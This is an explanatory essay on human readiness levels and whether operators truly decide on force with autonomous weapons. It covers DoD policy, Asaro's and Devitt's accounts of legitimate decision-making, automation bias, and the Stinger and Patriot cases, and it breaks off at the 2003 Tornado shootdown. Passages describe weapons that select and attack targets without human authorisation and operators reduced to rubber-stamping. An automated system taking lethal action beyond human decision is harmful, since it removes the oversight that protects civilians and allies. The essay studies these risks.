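# Human readiness levels and the operator's authority over autonomous weapons

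## When an operator counts as the one who decides

Human readiness levels are a nine-step scale for rating how ready a technology is for safe and effective use by its intended users. The rating is harder to interpret when the technology is a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself. A high level might show that operators can read the display and work the controls without showing that they decide on the use of force. Whether they do depends on what the weapon does, what role the operator has, and what conditions a person must meet for a decision to count as theirs.

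### Where the human stands

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that operators can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator" but still defines an operator as a person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), governments have not agreed on a common definition, and the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, with little regard to how sophisticated the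 machine is.

The operator's role usually takes one of three forms. In the first, a person chooses or approves each attack. Specialists call this "human in the loop", and it falls under the Pentagon's label "semi-autonomous". The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way: it can find a possible target, but the operator decides whether to engage or abort. In the second form, "human on the loop", a person supervises and the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed this for defending bases and crewed platforms against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, but never with humans as the selected targets. In the third, "out of the loop", the person is absent after activation. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars without further instruction.

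Which form applies depends on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", and that the drone could carry out the whole mission by itself, but its users reportedly choose to keep a person in the loop. The boundary is also unclear for semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes ago, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether anyone has chosen those targets. The categories may also change, since a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update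 the directive within 90 days.

Militaries now also plan for human-robot teaming, in which people and machines with some autonomy share tasks towards a common goal over time. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the US Army ordered faster fielding of "manned-unmanned teaming" and autonomous fires. Teaming does not settle the operator's role, because one person might approve strikes by one machine and only supervise another. S. Kate Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, describes AI that takes over perceiving, remembering, understanding and even reasoning in targeting, and in each case the human is left with something to check. If software labels an object as a military vehicle, somebody has to verify the label or trust it. According to a summary of her work,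 University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish treats the usual promise that human judgment can always override the automation as rhetoric. She finds shared control more complicated in practice, especially when someone has to answer for the result.

### Asaro's argument against delegation

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argued in 2012 that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to use lethal force to an automated process. His case starts from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians (distinction) and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage (proportionality).

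Asaro denies that either duty, distinction or proportionality, is a calculation. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian who seems to be helping the enemy loses protection only if the act is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to support one side to the detriment of the other. Whoever applies these tests has to interpret tactics, causes and intentions in a situation that no rule-writer foresaw. Proportionality leaves even more to judgment, because lives and military objectives have no fixed values to compare, and in Asaro's view the act of weighing them partly sets their values.

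Asaro then argues that an officer may delegate authority to a subordinate, who is also a responsible agent, but must still oversee what the subordinate does. A machine cannot receive this authority because it is not a responsible agent. Killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and Asaro thinks that only human control, supervision and responsibility can guarantee this. His conclusion does not depend on how well the machine performs, so even if software learned to distinguish civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier.

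Not everyone accepts this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed programming the laws of war into an "ethical governor" that would block unlawful attacks, and he thought such machines might obey the law better than frightened humans do. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that the moral objection rests on a principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law, which presupposes human agents throughout.

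The weakest point seems to be what counts as delegating. A commander who launches a Harpy into an area full of enemy radars has arguably decided to attack radars and used a tool to do it. The US government takes roughly this view. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy on "human judgment over the use of force" requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but not manual control of it. Asaro wants an informed human decision in every use of force. The disagreement is therefore largely about when the judgment has to happen and how specific it has to be. We can ask what a person needs in order to exercise judgment at all without settling that disagreement.

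### A working definition

Asaro holds that putting a human in the decision process is necessary but far from sufficient. The person must also have enough time to deliberate, have suitable training and information, and be accountable for the outcome. He imagines a poorly trained person who watches a list of targets stream across a screen, verifies each one and presses a button. Such a person may be no better than an automaton. Roff and Richard Moyes start from the same thought in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to UN talks in 2016. They write that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without awareness of what is going on, is not control in any substantive sense. "Meaningful human control" has since become a common demand, though people disagree about what it means.

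Devitt comes at the problem from the theory of moral responsibility. Drawing on the philosopher Matthew Talbert, she gives these conditions for holding a person responsible:

- agency, meaning that the decision is the person's own and nobody has coerced it;
- knowledge of the circumstances, which human factors researchers call situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next;
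- the capacity to act on one's intention while events unfold.

Someone who acts under coercion or restraint is not to blame. Neither is someone who acts on wrong or partial information, unless they kept themselves ignorant. A person is still to blame if they foresee harm and do nothing (recklessness) or fail to consider probable harm (negligence).

In a working definition drawn from both accounts, a legitimate decision-maker is a person with the authority, information, time, ability and freedom to decide otherwise, whom others can therefore fairly hold accountable. Authority and time come from Asaro, and both authors insist on information. Ability covers Asaro's demand for training and the capacity to act that Devitt describes. Freedom is what Devitt calls agency.

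Asaro lists accountability among the requirements on the human. If it stood alone as a requirement, though, a defence ministry could meet it by naming somebody to blame. The definition follows Devitt on this point, who holds that blame is fair only once the other conditions are met. It sets no thresholds, since neither Asaro nor Devitt specifies how many seconds of deliberation are enough or how much an operator must know about the software.

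Authority differs from the other conditions because a commander can grant it by order. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 directive, people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A superior can assign that duty to a lieutenant, but doing so does not give the lieutenant more time or a clearer picture of the target.

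### In charge and unable to decide

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself. Devitt recalls a medical model from the Covid-19 pandemic whose training scans showed some patients standing and others lying down. Patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict risk from posture. A doctor who accepted its score without checking would have been judging risk by posture too. Devitt worries that a targeting tool could identify lawful combatants so confidently and reliably, in the context it was built for, that its users stop checking its answers. She expects language models to make this worse because they give fluent reasons for their answers, and people tend to accept information that is easy to absorb.

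Vigilance also declines over time, even in people who intend to check. British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch, and psychologists have studied the effect since the end of the Second World War. Devitt finds the same problem in the 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. A year earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. By then the cars made few mistakes, and the remaining driver had nobody to talk to about hazards for hundreds of miles. The driver was looking at her phone when the car hit Herzberg.

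The same crash shows how an operator can have too little time to decide. The car's software identified the object ahead as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, reclassified it as "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert at 0.2 seconds. The driver took the wheel at 0.02 seconds. Nobody could have made a decision in response to that alert, although, as Devitt concedes, a driver watching the road could have seen the pedestrian and taken over earlier. For weapons, the lack of time is inherent in the task. The Pentagon's 2012 policy permitted supervised autonomy for defense against time-critical and saturation attacks, when the supervisor has the least time to use the veto.

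*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets the blame when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After the Uber crash, the local police chief told a reporter that the company would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's setup had disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time.

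Her most detailed case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up into a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot corrected by lowering the nose, the warning came back. American news coverage put the pilots' errors first. Under US aviation regulations the pilot in command is the "final authority" over an aircraft, and courts have consistently held pilots liable accordingly, although automation now does most of the flying. The autopilot had worked as certified, because its certification required only that it hand over control with a specified amount of notice, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

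Elish thinks the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall, and she does not claim that they were blameless. She is writing more about public perceptions of fault, mainly in the United States, than about legal liability. Operators also do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to its software, and the technicians escaped blame.

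Devitt gives a military example, the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed forty-two people. The military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, and the charity never learned who in the chain of command bore ultimate responsibility. The example fits only loosely, because the aircraft was a crewed gunship and punishment extended beyond the aircrew to a general.

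### Readiness as something to measure

Many of these failures begin in design, long before an operator sits down. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partially melted down in 1979, its control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. Elish notes that the official inquiry made human factors engineering, the design of systems around the people who run them, one of its central recommendations. If designers create such conditions, someone can look for them during development, which engineers already had a format for tracking in stages.

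Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989. The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* dates the scale's introduction to the 1980s and its expansion to nine levels to a 1995 white paper. That paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), describes the scale's purpose as assessing a technology's maturity and comparing maturity consistently across different kinds of technology.

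Each step up the technology readiness level (TRL) scale requires a more demanding demonstration. At TRL 1, scientists have observed and reported basic principles. At TRL 4, engineers have made components work together in a laboratory, and at TRL 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, which for some technologies can only be space. At TRL 9, the actual system has performed successfully in missions. A major upgrade does not keep the old rating. A new engine for an existing launch vehicle, for example, is rated on its own evidence.

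None of Mankins's nine TRL definitions mentions the people who operate the system. A technology at TRL 9 has worked in real missions, so presumably someone was able to operate it, but the rating doesn't show how hard that was or whether a different crew could do it again. Human readiness levels are an attempt to rate how well people can operate the system separately, on a nine-step scale of the same design.

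## The nine human readiness levels and how a rating is earned

### From a proposal to a Pentagon standard

In 2010, a speaker at a meeting of the Aerospace Medical Association first proposed a human counterpart to the TRL scale. A student at the Naval Postgraduate School in California developed the idea in a thesis, arguing that TRLs did not consistently capture the human side of a technology. By 2015, the chief scientist of the US Air Force was promoting a nine-level version.

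The military had worked on human readiness levels but never implemented them, according to *Setting standards*, a Sandia National Laboratories press release about the project. Judi See, a systems engineer at Sandia, heard the term in a talk in 2015 and looked it up. She then studied whether such a scale would be useful in Sandia's nuclear weapons programs. People working on those programs told her it would help them think more consistently about the human in the system. Their answer suggests that engineers would welcome the scale, but it doesn't show that using it leads to better systems.

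In 2019 See and Holly Handley, of Old Dominion University in Virginia, set up a working group with the Naval Postgraduate School to make the concept usable for engineers. In about a year, more than 30 specialists from government, the military, industry and universities defined all nine levels and wrote criteria for entering and leaving each one. They also tried the scale in tabletop exercises on historical cases in which people had struggled with a system (proponents cite the Stinger anti-aircraft missile as one such case).

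A committee of eleven, chaired by See, then wrote the formal standard. See told the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), which publishes the standard, that work had begun in September 2020. The committee's January 2021 draft, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (HFES, 2021), sets out the nine levels, the questions for rating them and several worked examples. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the standard in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400-2021, and HFES provides it for free.

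See was unsure whether any organisation would use the scale. Congress then required the Department of Defense to review it, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, announced the department's adoption of the scale on 1 August. Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said that until then it could not "quantify and communicate" the maturity of its human systems integration. This engineering discipline fits a system to its users through staffing, selection, training, interface design and safety. Adoption seems a fairly mild step. In the announcement, the department says programs can apply the scale within their existing engineering processes, and it names no level that a system must reach before troops receive it. Congress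 has also required the Federal Aviation Administration to review the standard, and See says the agency is working out how to use it.

Parts of the Army were already using the scale. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, a human factors engineer at the contractor CACI International, leads human systems integration for the Army office responsible for fire-support software, including the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which soldiers use to plan and direct artillery fire. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, citing an Army magazine article on an AFATDS upgrade, reports her as saying that she follows a user-centred design process aligned with the HRL scale. Her team looks for mismatches between the software and the soldiers who use it, and changes the software to fix them. She said soldiers have to process a lot of information very quickly, and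 a simpler system lets them concentrate on the job instead of memorising what the buttons mean.

According to Sandia National Laboratories, Savage-Knepshield has applied the scale to four Army programs for field artillery command and control. Neither Sandia nor the Pentagon reports the rating that any of these programs received, or compares soldiers' errors before and after. The case therefore shows that the scale can be used in a real design process, but not how much it improved the software. Simple controls free a soldier's attention for deciding whether to fire, but making the controls simple doesn't test that decision.

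The standard is due for reaffirmation or review every five years, so the next is due in 2026. See has been collecting users' suggestions for possible updates later that year. In June 2026, the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed HFES's 2021 edition as the most current.

### What happens at each level

The committee grouped the levels into three phases. HRLs 1 to 3 cover basic research and development, HRLs 4 to 6 cover demonstrations of the technology, and HRLs 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing, production and deployment. As a technology moves up the scale, the hardware, test setting and participants more closely resemble the final system, its operating environment and its users.

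| Level | Work | People taking part | Fidelity of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRL 1 | Basic research on human abilities, limits and behaviour | Whoever is available | Laboratory and paper studies |
| HRL 2 | Design guidelines, first task descriptions, choice of performance measures | Whoever is available, including users of older systems | Applied experiments and analysis of comparable systems |
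| HRL 3 | Requirements based on users' tasks, decisions and needs | Whoever is available | Rough proof of concept with parts not yet integrated |
| HRL 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of design options | Whoever is available | Simple mock-ups in a laboratory or controlled field setting |
| HRL 5 | Evaluation of prototypes to improve the design | People outside the design team who resemble the intended users | Working prototypes in simulations of parts of a mission |
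| HRL 6 | Completion of the human side of the design | Representative users | Functional prototype in a high-fidelity simulation or actual environment |
| HRL 7 | Verification that earlier recommendations are in the system and work | Representative users | Final development system in an operational environment |
| HRL 8 | Validation and approval for production and fielding | Representative users | Production system in mission operations |
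| HRL 9 | Operational use with continued monitoring | The intended users themselves | Fielded system across its operational envelope |

The operational envelope in the last row is the set of tasks and conditions within which people can safely operate the system.

One of the worked examples in HFES's draft is a helmet-mounted display, which projects text and icons onto a military pilot's visor, over the view outside. The aircraft is a mature system, but the display is new, so the display's rating starts from HRL 1. At that level, researchers study how the display affects depth perception, what contrast it needs against different backgrounds, and whether its weight could injure a pilot's neck in a hard turn or an ejection. At HRL 2, they turn the findings into design guidelines, such as making the helmet fit heads from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They also interview pilots who fly with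 the older head-up displays about possible errors and misuse.

At HRL 3 the guidelines become requirements, such as a maximum load on the neck during ejection, a manageable workload and accurate situation awareness. The engineers also carry out a cognitive task analysis, which lists the goals of every user role, the decisions the person has to make, and the information each decision requires. This is probably the most important step in the scale for anyone who wants to know whether an operator decides on the use of force, because the analysts have to record that the operator makes that decision and what he or she must know to make it. If they describe the role as monitoring a screen, the tests at later levels will measure how well people do that.

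The demonstrations start with models and mock-ups. At HRL 4 the team uses software tools to model the helmet's physical fit and estimate the pilot's workload. It also tests whether people can read sample text on prototype optics under realistic lighting and vibration. The team works out which functions to automate, how control passes between pilot and machine, and how the pilot can override the automation. At HRL 5 pilots fly parts of missions in a simulator while the engineers record task times, errors, workload and situation awareness. The engineers also use manikins on a test sled to study what the helmet does in a crash.

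At HRL 6, pilots use a functional prototype in a full-motion cockpit simulator, and the tests have to cover the full range of tasks, including emergencies and other rare events. By the end of this level the human side of the design is essentially finished, and later changes will cost much more. The team also sets up a system for tracking human problems after fielding. It can test this system by deliberately inducing errors and checking whether the categories lead investigators to the root cause, which a single category of "pilot error" would not do. The committee's reason for the tracking is that many problems people attribute to human error begin in designs poorly suited to human use. Elish made much the same complaint about accidents in which the operator absorbs the blame.

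At HRL 7, representative pilots test the display in a real cockpit in an operational environment. The experts' main job changes from recommending improvements to checking that the earlier recommendations are in the system and work. At HRL 8, they repeat the tests with the production-ready version, which is the last chance to fix anything before fielding. At HRL 9, the display is in service, and specialists collect reports of near misses and of the workarounds pilots have invented. A system stays at HRL 9 for as long as people use it, so trouble in service should lead to a repair or an upgrade project but would not lower the number.

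The display supports targeting and weapon cueing, and the engineers refine the flow of those tasks at HRLs 4 and 5. No step in the example addresses whether the pilot ought to fire. That omission is reasonable for a display, which doesn't change the pilot's authority over the weapons, but it would be harder to justify for a weapon that takes over target selection.

Much depends on who counts as a representative user. The committee means people with the range of characteristics that the team has identified as relevant to the intended users. They may or may not be the people who will finally operate the system. The draft suggests characteristics such as body size, sight, hearing, age, language and job title. For an autonomous weapon, it might matter more whether the test participants are used to refusing an order or stopping an attack. A team can list that as a relevant characteristic, but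 the definition does not require it.

The January 2021 draft requires teams to bring in representative users by HRL 5, but accepts that participants at that level may not fully match the target population. After an audit by ANSI, HFES (2023) invited comments on limited changes to the standard. The proposed text allows teams to collect early data from college students, retired operators or members of the design team, but rules out such samples from HRL 5 upwards.

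### From questions to a number

The 2021 draft lists yes-or-no questions for each level, with four at HRL 1, fifteen at HRL 3 and 99 in all. Many recur from level to level, but each time the answer must come from a more realistic test. At HRL 3, for example, the expert asks whether the team has evaluated possible divisions of work between human and machine. The expert asks this again at HRL 4 for tests with mock-ups, at HRL 5 for tests with working prototypes, and at every level up to HRL 8, where the answer must come from the production system in mission operations.

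The person who answers is a human systems expert, which the committee defines as a qualified professional with training or experience in human factors engineering or a related field, typically with an advanced degree or a certificate. For each level the expert goes through the same steps:

1. Choose the questions that are relevant to the system, since not every activity suits every technology.
2. Examine the evidence for each answer, such as task analyses, performance data and test reports.
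3. Judge whether the results are satisfactory for this stage of development.
4. Conclude that the system has met the level if the answer to every relevant question is yes.

The rating is, in effect, the highest level the system has met. *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (2024), an article in the journal *Systems Engineering*, describes this rating as a single number used to communicate a system's readiness for human use.

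Suppose the helmet display has met HRL 3 and the team wants to claim HRL 4. One of the fourteen questions at that level is whether the team has collected human performance data and found that they meet the chosen measures. The team gives volunteers a mock-up and asks them to rate their mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The committee uses this case to explain that the ratings must lie within an acceptable range before the level can advance; handing out the questionnaire is not enough. If the volunteers find the symbols exhausting to read, the answer is no, and the display stays at HRL 3 until a redesign brings the ratings down. If everything is in order, the team files its test report and starts drafting the plan for HRL 5.

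The expert decides what range is acceptable. The committee didn't set a maximum workload, a minimum accuracy or a required level of situation awareness, and it could hardly have done so for a scale meant to cover any technology, including training methods and operational concepts. Teams are supposed to write their own requirements at HRL 3, with clear measures they can test. A rating is therefore only as demanding as those requirements, which can't be seen from the number alone.

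The rules also allow a system to advance with known problems. If a system falls short of a critical guideline at HRL 6, the experts and the designers must agree on how to resolve the problem before the system advances to HRL 7. The same applies at HRLs 7 and 8, although the committee expects the final changes to be in the system by the end of HRL 8. This is sensible, since a program can't stop for every unfinished repair, but it means that a system at HRL 7 may still have a serious shortcoming and a plan to fix it. A commander deciding whether to rely on the weapon would want to read that plan as well as the rating.

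### Keeping pace with the technology

The committee designed the HRL scale to match the TRL scale one to one. For example, laboratory work on components at TRL 4 corresponds to laboratory work on models and mock-ups at HRL 4.

Mica Endsley, a former Air Force chief scientist who sat on the committee, told Sandia National Laboratories that the working group tried to map its levels to TRLs partly because generals and other decision-makers at the Pentagon already understood TRLs. The other reason is cost. According to research that HFES cites in the draft, a program has committed about 70% of its spending over the system's life by the time detailed design takes place, and changing a finished design can cost 60 to 100 times more. See says that once the design is fixed, all that remains is to train the user to cope with it.

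If the two ratings drift apart, the committee treats the gap as a risk to the program. Take the lag to be the TRL minus the HRL. In the text of the draft, the risk rises with the lag as follows:

| Lag of the HRL behind the TRL | Up to TRL 5 | From TRL 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| One level | Medium | High |
| Two levels | High | Very high |
| Three levels or more | Very high | Very high |

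Suppose engineers have validated a drone's components in a relevant environment (TRL 5), but its operator interface has only been through mock-up tests (HRL 4). The interface lags by one level, and the risk is medium because the team still has time to redesign it. If the drone reaches TRL 7 with its interface at HRL 6, the lag is still one level, but the risk is high. Engineers have essentially frozen the design by TRL 7, so fixing any problems found in operator tests will be expensive.

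The draft's text and chart give different risk levels for three combinations of TRL and HRL. For HRL 5 at TRL 6, a one-level lag, the text gives high risk and the chart gives medium. The chart is also one step lower than the text for HRL 4 at TRL 6 and for HRL 5 at TRL 7. The difference matters to a program manager because TRL 6 is the last stage before the design freezes. Readers can check the three values in the published edition. The text and chart match for both of the drone's ratings.

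The HRL can also be higher than the TRL, which is often harmless in the early stages. Another worked example in the draft is software for taking emergency calls and dispatching vehicles. Its designers can test sketches of the screens with users before anyone has written the working code, so the HRL may safely exceed the TRL by one or two levels. But no system can reach HRL 7 before TRL 7, because tests at HRL 7 require operational hardware and software.

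In the Pentagon's traditional buying process, the committee places HRL 7 before the decision to begin limited production, and HRL 8 before the first units can operate the system. Faster routes compress this schedule, and the one for urgent needs should deliver equipment in less than two years. The committee advises program managers to use the urgent route only where HRLs 1 and 2 are already complete, and considers it unsuitable for very new technologies whose human limitations and design guidelines nobody has yet established. It also warns that the shorter schedule raises the risk of fielding systems with poor human systems development. On the software route, developers release a first usable version at HRL 7 and the full version at HRL 9. The committee called its advice on all the newer routes preliminary because the Pentagon had only introduced them in 2020.

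### What the number means

A human readiness level records how much of the human-centred work on a technology a program has completed. Schwartz and Dodson (2021) describe it as an indication of "the maturity of human engineering efforts", and Endsley says it "lets people understand intuitively how much work has been done." From HRL 4 to HRL 8, the experts must also find people's performance satisfactory before the system can move up, so a team couldn't reach HRL 6 by running tests that its users failed. The rating still applies only to the technology, as tested with a sample of people, and not to the individual operator on duty.

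The draft HFES standard explicitly excludes the operators' current physical or mental readiness from its scope. A weapon has the same HRL whether its crew has slept well or is at the end of a twelve-hour watch. Fatigue can still affect the rating indirectly, because a team can include stress and tiredness among the conditions of use it tests. A good test report might show that operators start missing targets after six hours, but someone else would have to make sure that they don't work longer than that.

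The committee states this exclusion without arguing for it. The reason is probably that the scale is meant to help managers allocate money and time during development, when the future operators may not even have enlisted. A rating that changed with how well each crew had slept would not help them do that. The term is easy to misread because "human readiness" sounds like a property of humans.

The scale bears most directly on three of the conditions for a legitimate decision-maker, namely information, time and ability. Teams analyse what each decision requires, and they can measure situation awareness, workload, response times and the effects of training. The committee doesn't suggest measures of authority or freedom to decide otherwise. An expert could add them, for example by testing whether operators reject bad recommendations. The suggested measures could also be misleading, since an operator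 who approves every target within two seconds would score very well on response time.

The committee also chose not to prescribe how teams should carry out their assessments. It reasoned that other standards and each organisation's handbooks already describe the methods, and that the scale should build on them. Such work was lacking in an Army case recounted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), where the task analyses were incomplete and there was no requirement that soldiers be able to carry the equipment. Heather James, a committee member from the laboratory, said the engineers had not considered how human performance would affect the system as a whole. The HRL questions would presumably have revealed both gaps by HRL 3, if someone competent had been there to answer them.

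*Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) points out a limitation of the standard, which identifies no process for generating the data behind a rating and relies on policies that an organisation already has. An organisation whose policies lack detail will therefore have little evidence for its ratings. Two programs could both report HRL 6 even if one tested thirty operators in a demanding simulator and the other tested five in an easy one.

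The rating depends on the expert's judgment at almost every step, because the expert selects the questions and decides what counts as a good enough answer. The committee defends this by arguing that systems differ too much for a fixed checklist. Living conditions on board, for example, matter for a ship but hardly at all for office software. But in the draft, the experts who do the rating also work on the design, and one of the questions at HRL 3 is whether the program has engaged and funded them. From HRL 5 the test users must be independent of the design team, but the draft has no matching rule for the experts. The experts may well be candid, and they have professional reasons to be, but they are judging a product they helped to shape, and the program pays them.

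Giving several experts the same evidence and comparing their ratings could show how much this matters. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, the working group set out in 2019 to evaluate the scale's usability, reliability and validity. Sandia National Laboratories describes the tabletop exercises as a check on the scale's utility but gives no figure for agreement between raters. The committee cites no study of agreement in its 2021 draft either. Without such a study, it is hard to tell whether a weapon that one contractor's expert rates at HRL 7 would get a 5 from another's.

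## Stinger and Patriot, two air-defence weapons and their operators

### Eighteen steps to fire a missile

The Army case with the incomplete task analyses was the Stinger, a missile that one soldier fires from the shoulder at low-flying aircraft. Proponents of human readiness levels use it as their standard example of a weapon that performed much worse with soldiers operating it than its design predicted. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) reports that the Army fielded the Stinger at TRL 9 and that its designers had assumed perfect human performance. Soldiers found it too complicated because it took 18 steps to fire. When operators used it, the kill probability was "lower by 30%" than the design figure. The paper concludes that the HRL scale would have revealed the problem before fielding.

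A fall of 30% could be relative or in percentage points. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch*, the Army designed the missile to hit 60% of the time, and soldiers would have hit 30% of the time. On those figures the loss is 30 percentage points, or half of the weapon's effectiveness; a relative fall of 30% would have left a hit rate of 42%. The two accounts differ on whether the Army fielded the Stinger in that state. *The Human Touch* describes what would have happened "if it had been fielded as originally designed".

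The origin of the figures is less certain. See cites a newspaper story from September 1986, "Army finds Stinger too complex", and Johns Hopkins APL names no source. Both probably draw on a set of studies by the Army Research Institute, which began in 1983 after General Maxwell Thurman asked why new weapons made such poor use of soldiers. The institute's detailed report on the Stinger, by Robert Daws and colleagues, dates from 1984. Two related reports from the institute don't give 60% and 30% as test results for the missile, and according to one of them, many of the Stinger's requirements were classified. The figures are therefore better read as percentage points, but they come from later retellings.

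That report, Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel (1984), in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, does show how a weapon can lose so much. It multiplies two quantities:

*S* = *R* × *P*

*S* is the effectiveness of the whole system, *R* is the effectiveness of the equipment, and *P* is the probability that the gunner performs every task in the firing sequence correctly. If *R* is 0.60 and *S* is 0.30, as in Johns Hopkins APL's account, *P* must be 0.50. If all 18 steps matter and mistakes on them are independent, a fairly good gunner who gets each step right 96% of the time will complete the whole sequence correctly only about half the time.

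Nelson and colleagues estimated *P* from two field tests, one over flat American terrain in good visibility and one in the mountains of West Germany in poor visibility. They had no aptitude scores for the gunners, but the organisers had picked participants for their ability at the task, so the researchers assumed they had all scored in the upper half on the military's entrance test. They used 1980 tests of the Redeye, the Stinger's predecessor, to estimate how the lower half would do. The upper-half gunners reached the required level in 14 of 27 scenarios, which varied in visibility, warning, type of aircraft and direction of attack. Gunners from the lower half, who made up about 78% of the soldiers in the job, would not have reached it in any scenario.

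Promisel, Hartel and colleagues (1985), in *Reverse Engineering*, traced the Stinger's problems back through its development. Gunners found it especially hard to identify aircraft, judge their range and raise the launcher to the right angle above the target. The researchers also documented gaps in the task analyses and in the portability requirement, and concluded that the program could have dealt with all these problems early in engineering development.

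Their history also suggests that "assumed perfect performance" is too strong. Between 1970 and 1972 the Army and the Marines ran two joint tests of whether gunners could identify aircraft and engage them head-on. They concluded that gunners needed help with identification, and the finished Stinger includes an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which checks electronically whether an aircraft is friendly. The designers had considered the gunner, but not his whole job or the full range of people who would do it.

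Ordinary testing can find faults like these, because it needs only typical gunners, moving targets and someone to count the mistakes. By 1985 the U.S. Army Research Institute had developed an outdoor range with remote-controlled model aircraft that measured crews in this way, including Stinger crews. The soldier decided whether to fire the Stinger, and the faults mostly affected whether he could carry out a decision to shoot.

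### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army fielded in January 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on it since the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of its crews. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop, and the system doesn't fire until the operator authorises it. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, and the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

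A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, where it is much easier to misclassify an object. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode was also mostly all-or-none, so once it was on, operators had few chances to influence how the system chose and carried out an engagement.

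Studies that Hawley worked on during Patriot's development supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army fielded the system, it told crews not to use that mode. But from 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to authorise each step, so the crews switched to automatic mode. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down.

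Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, and he urged Patriot's system and training developers, without success, to be careful with automatic mode. After the war the Army gave operators less training and used less experienced crews.

### The shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed Patriot units to fire at such a threat in self-defence, and one shot down the Tornado, killing both crew members.

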